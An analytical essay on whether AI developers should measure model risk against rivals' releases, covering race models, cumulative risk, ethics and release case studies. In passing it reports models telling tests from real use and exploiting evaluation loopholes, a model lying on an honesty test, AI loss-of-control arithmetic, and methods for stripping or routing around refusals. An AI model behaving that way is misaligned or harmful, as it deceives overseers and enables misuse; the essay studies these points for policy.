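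A firm with no competitor would release at time 2.40, in the paper's arbitrary units, when further improvement no longer makes up for the delay. With a competitor, each firm wants to release just before the other, so both keep moving their releases earlier until 0.38, when releasing a poor model first is worth no more than releasing a good one later. The best release time for society, counting the harm, would be 2.64.

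Qi's model has no baseline rule, but one can add the cost of safeguards to the equations and solve them again. In this example, safeguards cost 0.1, a seventh of what the leader would earn from a perfect model released immediately. If both firms pay, the first release moves from 0.38 to only about 0.43. This small delay occurs because the follower pays later, and later costs weigh less. If only the leader pays, the first release moves to about 0.63. Burdening the leader alone therefore delays release about five times as much as burdening both firms, which agrees with the simple model. But 0.63 is still far below 2.64, so in this example a rolling baseline weakens the race but does not come close to ending it.

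A fixed baseline looks better in Qi's analysis of minimum standards. If a regulator bars release until a model reaches the socially best quality, both firms release at 2.64. The standard makes early release impossible rather than just expensive. In the simple model, c cancels under a fixed baseline and the race continues, but if no developer can release until its safeguards pass, developers race to finish their safeguards.

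Credible promises to wait would bring the firms to 2.40 without a regulator. But Felstead warns that fear of antitrust scrutiny may keep laboratories from making such agreements, including ones to pause when a model crosses a safety threshold.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the preprint. It assumes that better models are safer, which is reasonable when the risk is bad advice but backwards when the risk is that a model can design a pathogen. Its claim that both firms release at 0.38 also doesn't follow from its own payoffs. A firm that split the market at 0.38 would earn about 0.15, while one that let its rival go first and released at 2.40 would earn about 0.21. The equations therefore point to one early release and one late one, not to a cluster like the one in November 2025 that Qi treats as striking confirmation of the model.

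### A third developer that ignores the test

Now suppose there is a third developer, D, that will release without safeguards whatever the rule. If D goes first, it earns 100 and each of the others then earns 60, because three companies are sharing the market.

Under a rolling baseline, D's release removes the burden for everyone. A careful developer nets 50 by releasing before D and 60 by letting D go first. Both careful developers therefore wait, and D, the only company that doesn't obey the rule, releases first. The careful developers can then pass the test without any safeguards.

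Under a fixed baseline, a careful developer that follows D still pays the 50 and nets only 10, while one that goes ahead of D nets 50. Both careful developers therefore have a strong reason to hurry, but with their safeguards in place. The public ends up facing one unguarded model, whereas it could face three under the rolling baseline.

Under a rolling baseline, one careless release of an equally capable model is enough to set the standard for the whole industry, however many careful developers there are. Williams and colleagues call this a "race to the bottom" and write that measuring risk against competitors "enables the least responsible actor to set the industry baseline". They think other developers could lower their safeguards to avoid a competitive disadvantage, given how intense the competition is, unless a government or regulator can step in.

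This argument holds even if the common claim about speed is wrong. A rule can slow the race to be first and still lower the standard for every later developer. In the example with D, the careful developers wait and then drop their safeguards, because c is greater than zero and nothing obliges them to bear it.

How far the standard falls depends on the rule's wording. For instance, OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival would still place some burden on OpenAI.

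The forum post *marginal risk is bs* calls marginal reasoning anti-cooperative and criticizes the norm more than any one company. Once D has released, each careful developer gains by dropping its safeguards. The damage comes from writing that calculation into everyone's policy when the developers could have tried to agree that none of them would build a system with unacceptable risks.

### What the careful latecomer earns

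Suppose that building the safeguards accounts for 30 of the burden of 50, and running them accounts for the other 20. A latecomer that built its safeguards before D's release ends up with 60 − 50, or 10, if it keeps them on. If it turns them off, it ends up with 30, because it can't recover the 30 that went into building them. A follower that never started building safeguards ends up with 60.

The latecomer would also earn 10 under a fixed baseline that bound the two careful developers but not D, and so would the other follower. Under the rolling baseline, however, the other follower earns 50 more than the latecomer and can spend that money on computing power or lower prices.

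If customers will pay more for a guarded model, the latecomer keeps its safeguards on as long as the premium is above 20, because it has already spent the 30 needed to build them. A developer that hasn't started building needs a premium above 50. Companies that built early may therefore stay careful after a careless release, while others never build safeguards at all. Developers also have a reason to delay building, since one that expects D to release soon can save 30 by waiting.

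### When a disaster would hit the racers too

The developers in these examples don't suffer from the harm they cause. In several models of AI races, however, a disaster would ruin the companies too.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes the oldest of these models, in which several teams race to build the first true AI. Each team has a randomly drawn skill level and chooses a precaution level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus precaution wins. The winner's precaution level is the probability that its AI works safely. If it does not, the result is a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. A safe AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the losers, where e is the "enmity" between teams.

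When no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, a team that cuts its precautions slightly gains a better chance of winning, which is worth more when enmity is higher. It also runs a slightly higher risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway. The two effects balance when precaution equals m/(en), where e is enmity, n is the number of teams and m is the range of possible skill. If the formula gives more than 1, teams take full precautions. With two teams, maximum enmity (e = 1) and m = 1, precaution is one half and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance of disaster is 80%. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, it is zero.

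Enmity corresponds roughly to V1 − V2, since it measures how much worse it is to lose than to win. The main difference from the simple model is that precautions slow a team down instead of costing it money, so a careful team is more likely to lose.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information about teams' skill makes disaster more likely. In the example with two teams, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if the teams learn their own skill levels, and it is also 67% if they learn each other's. When everyone's skill is public, the winner takes precautions in proportion to its lead and takes almost none if the runner-up is close behind. Anthropic's promise to delay only when it has a significant lead similarly makes caution depend on its lead. A rolling baseline requires this kind of information about rivals, because a developer can't tell whether it is a follower without knowing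 what they can do.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion about information. In their model, two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance, while safety research progresses at its own steady pace. When the more capable firm gets ahead of safety, both firms face a risk of permanent ruin. If that risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, but mutual restraint can be. At levels in between, either can happen. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before the other responds.

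The two papers differ because Armstrong and colleagues let each team choose only once, so a team that learns its rival is close can only cut its own precautions. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms watch each other continuously, so each can hold back on the understanding that the other will too. AI development looks closer to the second situation, because developers release models every few months and see one another's products, although they don't see everything their rivals run internally.

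Fudenberg and Koh's model also includes a version of the idea behind rolling baselines. Risk in the model depends only on the more capable of the two firms, so a firm that is behind adds no risk until it overtakes, even if its AI is dangerous too. When restraint holds, the leader pauses some distance ahead of safety while the follower catches up at full speed. The whole duty to hold back therefore falls on the leader. This follows from the assumption about risk, since the model has no rule assigning the duty.

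Firms may race even when they share the risk of disaster. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) considers a race for general AI in which the second mover faces the same probability of total loss whatever it does. Because waiting protects nobody, firms deploy as fast as they can, even when they expect to lose money. A loss that falls equally on leader and follower doesn't affect a firm's choice between leading and following, and the same is true of a burden that both developers bear.

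Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race between three laboratories, each of which decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its AI more capable. The race runs from AI that can automate software engineering for machine learning to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. Racing laboratories cover this period in 18 months, with an assumed 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule on research spending, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be 4.1%.

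Safety spending alone does much less in this model. If a rule raised every laboratory's safety share from 5% to 25% of its computing power but didn't limit its speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 53.6%. Each laboratory would still gain as much from arriving early, so equal safeguards under a fixed baseline may do less to calm the race than supporters might expect.

One laboratory acting alone also achieves little in Gan's model, because if it slows to the coordinated pace, its rivals slow only part of the way. But if every laboratory published its findings immediately, all three would slow down, because none could get ahead. In the simple model, V1 would then equal V2. This is a limiting case, since real publication is late and incomplete, as Gan acknowledges.

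### The numbers that decide the answer

The AI race models from Armstrong and colleagues, Qi, Fudenberg and Koh, and Gan do not contain a baseline rule, and neither do the market-entry models of Dai and colleagues. They can show how developers might respond to a burden, a prize or a shared danger. Applying them to rolling baselines requires specifying who pays, as the simple model does, and the answer then depends on how V1 − V2 compares with qc.

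The papers don't measure either quantity. Qi chooses the 70% market share. Gan assumes that racing laboratories put half their computing power into research, then calculates how strong the contest must be to make them do so, so the result isn't evidence that the contest is strong. If the race took less than about 13 months instead of 18, no strength of contest would produce the assumed behaviour. The 75% chance of catastrophe comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan describes the numbers as a scenario, not as estimates.

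The simple model covers only one release, but a company that follows today may lead next year, and customers it won early may stay through both releases. The model also leaves out the pride, fear and publicity that affect the timing of releases. And it treats c as the same for every company, although one with experienced safety staff could probably build the same safeguards for less and so have less to fear from going first.

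Even if we knew the payoffs exactly, we couldn't tell whether a rolling baseline had caused a particular decision. The model predicts a fast, unguarded release when q is low, when the head start is very valuable, or when there is no rule at all. A developer that delays for a long time may be hoping to follow, or its AI model may just not be ready. To tell these explanations apart, we would need a case in which a rival's release changed what a developer had to do but barely changed its technology or customers.

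## Whether a follower's model really adds no risk

Developer B passed the rolling test in the running example because its unguarded model raised the yearly chance of an attack by only 0.05 percentage points, from 1.5% to 1.55%. That figure was given in the example, but a real company would have to estimate it, largely from information about another company's product. For some dangers, the second model adds nearly as much risk as the first.

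### What B could get wrong

B can err at any of the three steps that Williams and colleagues set out, by misjudging A's capability, A's safeguards, or the effect of weakening its own safeguards.

The dangerous mistake about capability is to overrate A's model. If A's model can't guide an amateur through an attack, the baseline is still 1.0%. B is then the first mover without knowing it, and its unguarded model adds 0.5 points.

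When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model had crossed the threshold for its stricter safeguards, but it applied them as a precaution. A follower that is unsure how capable a rival's model is should also err toward more protection. It should assume the rival's model is less capable than it looks, so that it can't use that model as an excuse for weaker safeguards. A company that routinely assumes the worst about every model could overestimate the rival's and so underestimate the risk its own model adds.

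B could run its own tests on A's model, and developers have occasionally collaborated on evaluations. But Tse and colleagues warn that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. They add that most evaluations still don't systematically compare a model with the tools people already have.

When B assesses A's safeguards, the dangerous mistake is to underrate them. A may keep some measures secret for commercial or security reasons. Others, such as steps A took before release, may not show in the model's behaviour. Two companies can also reach the same level of protection by different methods, so B may look for its own kind of filter, fail to find it, and wrongly conclude that A has no safeguards. If A's hidden safeguards hold the risk at 1.2%, B's model, which has no safeguards, fails the test, as it would after any careful first release.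 Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways to measure even their own safeguards.

The last step requires B to decide how large an increase counts as meaningful, which safeguards it can relax, and by how much.

Fairly good judgment at each step may not be enough. Suppose B has an 80% chance of being right at each of the three steps, and that its errors are independent. It is then right about all three only 51% of the time. If any error means that B adds 0.5 points instead of 0.05, its expected addition is about 0.27 points, and B fails its own test once it allows for its mistakes. If B instead has a 95% chance of being right at each step, the expected addition falls to about 0.11 points and B passes. These numbers are invented, but they show how good B's information has to be before it can use the 0.05 figure.

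### Attackers with a choice of models

Suppose B gets the first two steps right, and A's model is as capable as B's and has no safeguards. Whether B's safeguards still protect anyone then depends on what attackers do. According to Williams and colleagues, the risk of misuse stays the same when B lowers its safeguards only if attackers know about A's model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. They rate the first two conditions as questionable and the third as unlikely to hold.

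An attacker may not know that A's model can help, since information about dangerous abilities isn't always public. Switching models is probably easy in most cases, but moving from a chatbot on a website to an open-weight model can require computing power and some technical skill. An attacker might also stay with a well-known model that is less capable than an obscure one.

These two conditions determine how many attackers A's model reaches. Assume that every attacker contributes equally to the risk and that B's model would reach everyone A's misses. The figure of 0.05 points is then right if A's model already reaches ten in eleven of the attackers either model could help. If it reaches only two-thirds of them, B adds 0.25 points and fails. B passes as long as A's model reaches at least 71%.

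The excuse is therefore weakest for the best-known companies. If A is a small, little-known laboratory and B has one of the most popular chatbots in the world, many would-be attackers already have an account with B. A test that compares only what the two models can do does not account for this.

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) provides experimental evidence against the third condition. In its experiments, a capable model with safeguards did the difficult but innocent parts of a harmful task, and a weaker model that seldom refused did the easy but malicious parts. When the task was to write working code with a deliberate security flaw, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B together succeeded 43% of the time. Neither succeeded more than about 3% of the time alone, because Opus nearly always refused and Llama mostly lacked the skill.

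Other pairs gained much less. Mixtral 8x7B succeeded 25% of the time alone and 31% with help from Opus. These models are long out of date, and the percentages are rough because one AI model wrote the programming questions and another marked the answers. But a jump from 3% to 43% is too large for lenient marking to explain.

In the experiment, the capable model kept all its safeguards and still helped, because nobody had asked it for anything harmful. This shows that *releasing* a capable model can add risk when a weak model without safeguards is already available, and B would miss that risk if it tested its model in isolation. The experiment is weaker evidence that B adds risk by *dropping* its safeguards, because refusals of this kind did not block the route.

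In Jones and colleagues' setup, two copies of the same model are no better than one, and an attacker gains from a second model only if its strengths differ from the first's. But two models that both cross a threshold in biology will seldom be identical. If A's model is better at planning and B's is better at troubleshooting, an unguarded model from B still helps an attacker who already has A's.

Sometimes all three conditions hold, or nearly hold. Suppose A has published the weights of a well-known model that anyone can run cheaply, and B releases a lightly modified copy. Tse and colleagues accept that an open model adds minimal risk if it only repeats abilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere. Filters on B's copy would barely inconvenience an attacker, and making B spend a year building them would add very little safety. Even in this case, Tse and colleagues caution that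 comparing the models on release day doesn't establish how much harm an open-weight model could go on to cause.

### Dangers that grow with every release

The argument for B assumes that an attacker who can't use B's model will use A's instead. Some harms don't involve this substitution because nobody is trying to cause them.

Bad health advice is one example. Suppose an unguarded chatbot seriously harms one user in a million each year. If A's chatbot has 50 million users, it harms 50 people a year. If B, with 200 million different users, then drops its safeguards, its chatbot harms another 200, four times as many as A's. Williams and colleagues make the same point about chatbots that worsen a user's mental health or assist a suicide attempt. They suggest that harms from the way AI reshapes institutions and incentives might also grow with each deployment.

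This counts against the general claim that a second unguarded model changes nothing, but it matters less for the companies' competitor clauses, because most harmful advice falls outside the severe-risk frameworks those clauses belong to.

Loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human direction, does fall inside many frameworks. Suppose each of *n* unguarded models has an independent chance *p* of causing such an event. The chance that none of them does is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one does is

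1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each model independently carries a 1% risk, two models together carry a 1.99% risk, so the second adds 0.99 percentage points, almost as much as the first. With ten models, the total is about 9.6%. A rolling baseline barely helps B here, because it subtracts the risk from A's model but not the 0.99 points that B's model adds.

The laboratories in the forum post *marginal risk is bs* are a case of this kind. If each has a 1% chance a month of starting a pandemic, the second raises the monthly chance of a pandemic by 0.99 percentage points. The analogy is persuasive partly because the second laboratory makes the world more dangerous, so we can't learn much from it about a follower that adds almost no risk.

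Independent risks are one end of a range. In general, the risk from two models is the sum of their separate risks minus the chance that both fail. Suppose each model has a 1% risk, and B's would fail in half of the cases in which A's does because the companies train their models in similar ways. The combined risk is then 1.5%, of which B adds 0.5 points. If B's model fails in exactly the same cases as A's, the total stays at 1% and B adds nothing. B's defence would then be that its model has the same flaw as A's, which doesn't show that the model is safe.

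The total could also exceed 1.99%. Williams and colleagues suggest that several escaped models might amplify one another's harmful behaviour, or exchange code and become harder to control. They don't estimate how likely that is, and the formula doesn't include it.

### Risk creep

Small increases in risk can add up even if each one passes the test. Suppose five developers release models one after another, each slightly more capable than the last, and each raises the chance of an attack by 0.1 percentage points. All five pass on a rolling baseline because the limit is 0.2 points. Together, though, they raise the chance of an attack from 1.0% to 1.5%, the same increase that made Developer A fail the test with a single release.

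| Release | Chance of attack before | Chance of attack after | Rolling test (limit 0.2 points) | Total added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0% | 1.1% | passes | 0.1 points |
| Second | 1.1% | 1.2% | passes | 0.2 points |
| Third | 1.2% | 1.3% | passes | 0.3 points |
| Fourth | 1.3% | 1.4% | passes | 0.4 points |
| Fifth | 1.4% | 1.5% | passes | 0.5 points |

A fixed baseline would stop this sequence at the third release, because that model is capable enough to raise the chance from 1.0% to 1.3% by itself, compared with a world without any of the models. But if the five models were equally capable and added to the risk only because each reached different people, each would add 0.1 percentage points by itself and pass the fixed test too. In that case, only a limit on the total risk would prevent the combined increase.

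A single company can produce the same result by releasing one large improvement in instalments. In *marginal risk is bs*, the AI researcher David Scott Krueger points out that a developer can take smaller steps to reduce the marginal risk of each one without slowing down. The number of companies also matters. If ten each add 1% in a month, Krueger writes, the increase is 10%.

Small increases in risk are also hard to detect. If a developer can estimate the risk only to within 0.2 points, it can't distinguish an increase of 0.1 from no increase, even if it is the fifth in a row. Ziosi and colleagues warn that shifting baselines may let absolute risk rise undetected across the industry while giving a false sense of safety. Developers don't share a baseline either, so an outsider can't just add up the increases they report.

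A rolling rule permits creep, but the arithmetic doesn't prove that creep is happening. Williams and colleagues call it plausible, especially if nobody monitors the total. The baseline can also fall. The Frontier Model Forum objects to fixed standards partly because threats change for reasons unrelated to AI. If hospitals get better vaccines or software companies fix security flaws, the total risk may drop even as each new model adds a little. A developer that keeps comparing its models with the world of 2023 would have to account for those changes separately.

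### Two developers or three

Krueger's post also reasons that, since there are only three to ten frontier developers, the marginal risk from one of them should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. If the total is an unacceptable chance of human extinction, a tenth of it is probably unacceptable too. The discussion under the post shows where this calculation fails.

A commenter replied with a counterexample. In it, three developers each have an independent 80% chance of building a superintelligent AI that could kill everyone, and each has only a 10% chance of aligning it well enough that it won't. The first superintelligent system decides the outcome, because a well-aligned one would hold off any misaligned ones that came later.

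| Developers | Chance that at least one succeeds | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

The commenter's totals for two and three developers are both correct. With three developers, the chance that all of them fail is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. At least one therefore succeeds 99.2% of the time, and nine-tenths of that gives a total risk of 89.28%. The first developer accounts for about four-fifths of this total. The third adds 2.88 points, but under Krueger's rule of thumb it would have added a third of the total, or nearly 30 points.

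Krueger agreed that the estimate had been too naive but said it is more accurate when the risks are smaller, which is also correct. If three developers each carry an independent 1% risk, the total is 2.97%, and the third developer adds 0.98 points, almost exactly a third. Followers therefore add little risk if each developer is very likely to cause a catastrophe, but if the chance is a few per cent, each follower adds almost as much as the leader, unless the risks are closely correlated.

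The figure of 2.88 points also depends on the assumption that only the first system matters. If any misaligned system could kill everyone, whether or not it came first, each developer would have an independent 72% chance of causing the catastrophe. The total risk would be 92.2% with two developers and 97.8% with three, so the third would add about 5.6 points, roughly twice the 2.88 figure.

The commenter agreed with Krueger that such calculations leave out the possibility of coordination. The calculations also leave out the greater chance that somebody will defect when there are more parties. Both omissions make the third developer look safer than it is, because its arrival may change how the other two behave.

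The three developers in the example are identical, and each can truthfully claim that the risk would be only 2.88 points lower without it. Those differences add up to 8.64 points, but the total risk is 89.28%. If each developer answers only for the difference it makes, no one answers for the remaining 80.64 points.

### "Someone else will do it"

Philosophers have argued about this kind of gap for decades. *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover, 2003), the Polish version of an essay on whether it matters if I do it, begins with a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if the country did no such research, but truthfully adds that somebody else would do the work anyway.

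The excuse is hard to dismiss for anyone who judges acts by their consequences. As Kagan (2011) explains in *Do I Make a Difference?*, consequentialism condemns an act only when it makes a difference, yet many acts that each make no difference can together produce a terrible result. A consequentialist wants to condemn those acts but seems to have no grounds for doing so.

Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that it is a mistake to ignore the effects of what people do together. On that view, A and B may both act wrongly if their releases together make an attack possible, even if either release alone would have been enough. Parfit retracted this view in *What We Together Do* (1988), a rough draft defending act consequentialism, which states "I now believe that the mistake was mine" and argues that we never need to appeal to those joint effects. B would then be responsible only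 for the difference that B itself makes.

That is the more favourable view for B, but it doesn't clear B altogether. B still adds 0.05 points of risk, which means five expected deaths a year if the attack would kill 10,000 people. B also has to act without knowing the true figure, and a developer that is right 80% of the time at each of the three steps should expect to add 0.27 points. Risk creep raises a similar issue. *Parfit and Moral Mathematics* (Shrader-Frechette, 1987) discusses acts with "allegedly imperceptible effects" that together cause perceptible harm. A step of 0.1 points may be too small for any test a developer can run to detect, but it still increases the risk.

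The indirect effects may be larger than the direct ones. According to Pomona College's course notes on Glover's essay (*Ethical Theory Spring 2021*, 2021), an act that seems to make no difference can still make one if it starts or feeds a spiral. For example, someone might vote for a party that always loses because a drop in its vote could discourage other supporters. If B's decision to drop its safeguards persuades C to do the same, B's contribution includes some of C's risk.

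The notes also discuss fairness. When one person stops pushing a stalled car, the others have to push harder. Glover thinks staying home on election day is different because it doesn't add to anyone's work. According to the notes, though, someone who cares about fairness objects to the shirking itself, however it affects the others. B's case looks more like the election, because C's filters cost the same to run whether or not B has any. But B makes C's effort less useful, because an attacker whom C turns away can also try B.

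*Overdetermination and Obligation*, a later chapter on acts that make no difference individually, rejects Parfit's 1984 view for another reason. It argues that the intentions of the people who act determine whether such acts are right or wrong. Neither A nor B wants an attack, so judging by intentions distinguishes them more clearly from a terrorist than from each other. It might still distinguish a company that dropped its safeguards to help legitimate biologists from one that did so to save money.

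Benefits complicate the comparison further. Another commenter told Krueger that people at AI companies justify their work by the belief that it improves the odds of a good future, not by its low marginal risk. That reasoning is closer to a case by the philosopher Bernard Williams, which Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2019) also discusses. A captain will shoot twenty villagers unless Jim, a visitor, shoots one of them. If Jim does, nineteen villagers live, and the one he shoots would have died anyway. Krueger answered that the target was the "institutionalization" of marginal risk as a concept, not anybody's personal reasons. The distinction matters because a written rule in a safety framework also covers companies whose releases have no such benefit.

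### Two careless mines or three

In the asbestos analogy that Williams and colleagues use, a but-for test can fail badly when exposure at any two mines is enough to cause the cancer. Suppose only two of the five mines were careless. The worker would have stayed healthy if either had taken precautions, so each is a but-for cause and each is liable. If a third mine was careless too, the worker would still have fallen ill had just one of the three taken precautions, so none is a but-for cause and none is liable under the test.

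Where courts abandon the but-for test in such cases, a developer could pass its own rolling test, release a model without safeguards, and still be liable for any resulting harm.

The analogy fits best if several models contributed to one person's injury, as in Williams and colleagues' example of sexual images generated without the victim's consent. If an attacker used only A's model, B is in a much better position than any of the mine owners, who all exposed the worker to asbestos. If the attacker used only B's, B has to argue that the attacker would otherwise have used A's, which is the same excuse the weapons scientist gave. The asbestos cases aren't a direct rebuttal to that excuse, because every owner in them contributed to the worker's exposure. Williams and colleagues think the legal risk to companies is real in principle but leave a full analysis to others.

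## What actual releases show

The clearest evidence that a rolling baseline had changed a developer's behaviour would be a public statement citing a rival's model as the reason for releasing its own or dropping a safeguard. It would also be suggestive if a follower spent less on safety than the first mover did on an equally capable model, but developers seldom publish such figures. If a first mover held a model back and lost its lead, that would show the competitive disadvantage of caution, but this could also happen without a baseline rule.

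Timing alone proves little. The leading companies release models every few months anyway, and one that releases a model soon after a rival may be trying to win the rival's customers or keeping to its own schedule. So it matters a good deal what reasons a company gives and whether they concern risk or business.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

OpenAI came close to making B's argument in August 2025, when it released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company compared the larger of the two with models that people could already use. Because OpenAI can't add a filter to a model after people have downloaded it, the team gave more weight than in earlier releases to "differential harm", its term for the change in malicious capability relative to existing technology. The team writes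 that the results "contributed to our decision to release the model".

A determined attacker would retrain gpt-oss before misusing it, so the team did the same before testing it. In one round of training, the team rewarded the model for complying with dangerous requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, and the model kept its general abilities. For biology, the team then trained it to research questions with a web browser, using specialist data that included laboratory protocols with planted errors. For hacking, the team used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a system to find hidden text. The team assumed an attacker with technical skill and millions of dollars' worth of computing power who couldn't build such a model from scratch.

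In biology, the team compared the retrained model with three open-weight models from Chinese developers (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that didn't refuse requests.

| Biology test | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Retrained gpt-oss against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory know-how, multiple choice | one point better | about level with Kimi K2 |
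| Finding errors in protocols | worse | slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers on creating a biological threat | worse | level with all three, within the noise |
| Working out why an experiment failed | worse | clearly better |

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average the retrained model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. In hacking, every version of gpt-oss did worse than o3, the only model used for comparison, and no model completed a simulated network attack without hints.

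OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its High threshold in both areas, so a model no better than o3 was probably below it too. That comparison would have been a reason to release gpt-oss even if the Chinese models had never existed. Only the comparison with the Chinese models was a rolling one. Wallace and colleagues concluded from it that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capability already available but didn't substantially advance it. OpenAI didn't need its competitor clause, which covers only areas where a rival's system has reached High.

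In one way the test probably exaggerated what gpt-oss would add, because the team retrained its own model but not the other three, and so underestimated what attackers could already do with those. When it compared the models without browsing, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. In other ways the team may have underestimated the addition, because its training data was fairly small and it measured only what the models could do. It did not measure how many people would use them, and attackers who had never heard of Kimi K2 might well have heard of OpenAI.

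Some of the scores were also uncertain by several percentage points, about as much as the gap between gpt-oss and DeepSeek R1 on SecureBio's tests. Risk creep would be very hard to detect with such imprecise scores. The retrained gpt-oss was generally the most capable open-weight model on biology, so the next developer to run the same comparison would start from a slightly higher baseline. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of open-weight releases could reach High or Critical capability without any clear jump, and they advised developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

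### Safeguards on gpt-oss

Followers sometimes add safeguards anyway, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. It trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, screened hazardous biological material out of the training data, and roughly halved the share of several biology datasets. A developer interested only in the comparison with existing open-weight models might have skipped some of that work.

The safeguards would have done little to stop a determined attacker, since the team's own retraining removed nearly all of the refusals. Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut. The two did about equally well on biology. A rival that copied the data cut would probably have gained very little protection.

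### Standards that slipped without a competitor clause

Developers have also fallen short of their own frameworks, or changed them, without making B's argument. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher describes four cases from 2025 and early 2026. The research comes from the Midas Project, which tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies.

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it classed as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework called for safeguards against misalignment at that level, and the company acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the standard. It argued that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement applied only to models that could also act autonomously over long periods.

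Google released a new version of its Deep Think mode the same month. It scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, up from 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, but Google at first said its safety evaluations of the older model still applied. When the Midas Project asked again, Google said it had run additional evaluations. xAI had promised not to deploy any model that lied more than half the time on a test of honesty, and a week later it released one that lied 71.9% of the time. xAI justified the release by saying the model was for coding.

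Only Anthropic mentioned competitors, and it did so when it dropped its promise to pause. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead", as Semafor also reported.

None of the four companies invoked a competitor clause, and OpenAI's own rules would have required it to announce doing so. OpenAI may have had no equally capable rival model without safeguards to cite for GPT-5.3-Codex. It may also have found it easier to read its own requirement narrowly than to meet the clause's four conditions for relaxing a safeguard. An unused clause is therefore poor evidence that a company kept its safeguards in place.

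The reasons in these cases also help separate the effect of a baseline from ordinary commercial pressure. An excuse from a rolling baseline should cover only the capability that the rival has released, and it should lapse if the rival adds safeguards. Commercial pressure affects any safeguard that requires money or time, whether the company is first or tenth to release. OpenAI's biology comparison for gpt-oss was specific in the way a baseline excuse should be, since it examined what people could already do with other models in that area.

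Anthropic rewrote its whole policy and named no rival model whose safeguards were too weak. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, blamed the old rule instead. In a passage that Gallagher quotes, he wrote that it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". A finding that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced a commercially devastating slowdown while competitors kept building, but Karnofsky didn't think Anthropic had actually made unreasonable calls.

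That pressure came from a strict rule, not a rolling one. It is a reason to expect the burden to bind less reliably (a lower q in the simple model) when a company assesses its own work and a lot of money depends on the result. Gallagher concludes that Anthropic's old policy failed because it applied only to Anthropic. Replacing a rolling baseline with a fixed one wouldn't have solved that problem.

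### GPT-2 and the students who copied it

OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019 is the best-known early case of a first mover holding back. In February it announced the model but published only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full one to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August. Also in August, two researchers at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own copy of the full model, made with about $50,000 of cloud computing. They thought this was reasonable partly because others could build one the same way.

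OpenAI released the original in November. It noted that others had published larger models since August, but said it had kept to its schedule to give the field a complete example of a staged release. It could have cited the copy as a reason to drop the schedule at once.

OpenAI, the first mover, waited nine months, and during that time other developers copied its model and then built larger ones. The case is a weak guide to how a company would behave with billions of dollars at stake, because OpenAI earned little from its models at the time and no developer had a safety framework.

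### Anthropic and the Mythos models

Anthropic had much more to lose in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview but kept it from general release. It considered the model too good at finding security flaws to be safe for general use, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #75*. OpenAI had already released GPT-5.3-Codex with disputed safeguards, but a rolling baseline would have excused only as much hacking ability as that model had, leaving Anthropic as the first mover for anything beyond it.

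On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which it described as similar in capability to Mythos Preview. Fable 5 had safeguards that blocked high-risk requests in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Anthropic also produced Mythos 5, a version without the strict safeguards. No model had scored higher than Fable 5's 53.3% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very difficult academic questions. Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.8 scored 45.7%.

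The Next Web reported that Fable 5 came first on all the major benchmarks, which for a short time put Anthropic clearly ahead of its rivals in AI that the public could use. No rival's release during those two months had overtaken it. The case counts against the idea that a careful first mover must lose its place. Waiting presumably still cost Anthropic revenue, since it could have sold a lot of access to Mythos Preview in the meantime.

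On 12 June the US government ordered restrictions on Fable 5, which also threatened the lead. Anyone using Anthropic's results that summer to measure the reward for going first would have to separate the effect of the delay from the effect of the order.

Amodei later listed the Mythos delay among choices that had been very costly to Anthropic and good for safety. Mowshowitz agrees that these choices came at substantial cost, but thinks other considerations forced the company into several of them, in ways the public couldn't easily see. Outsiders can't tell how much of the delay was voluntary.

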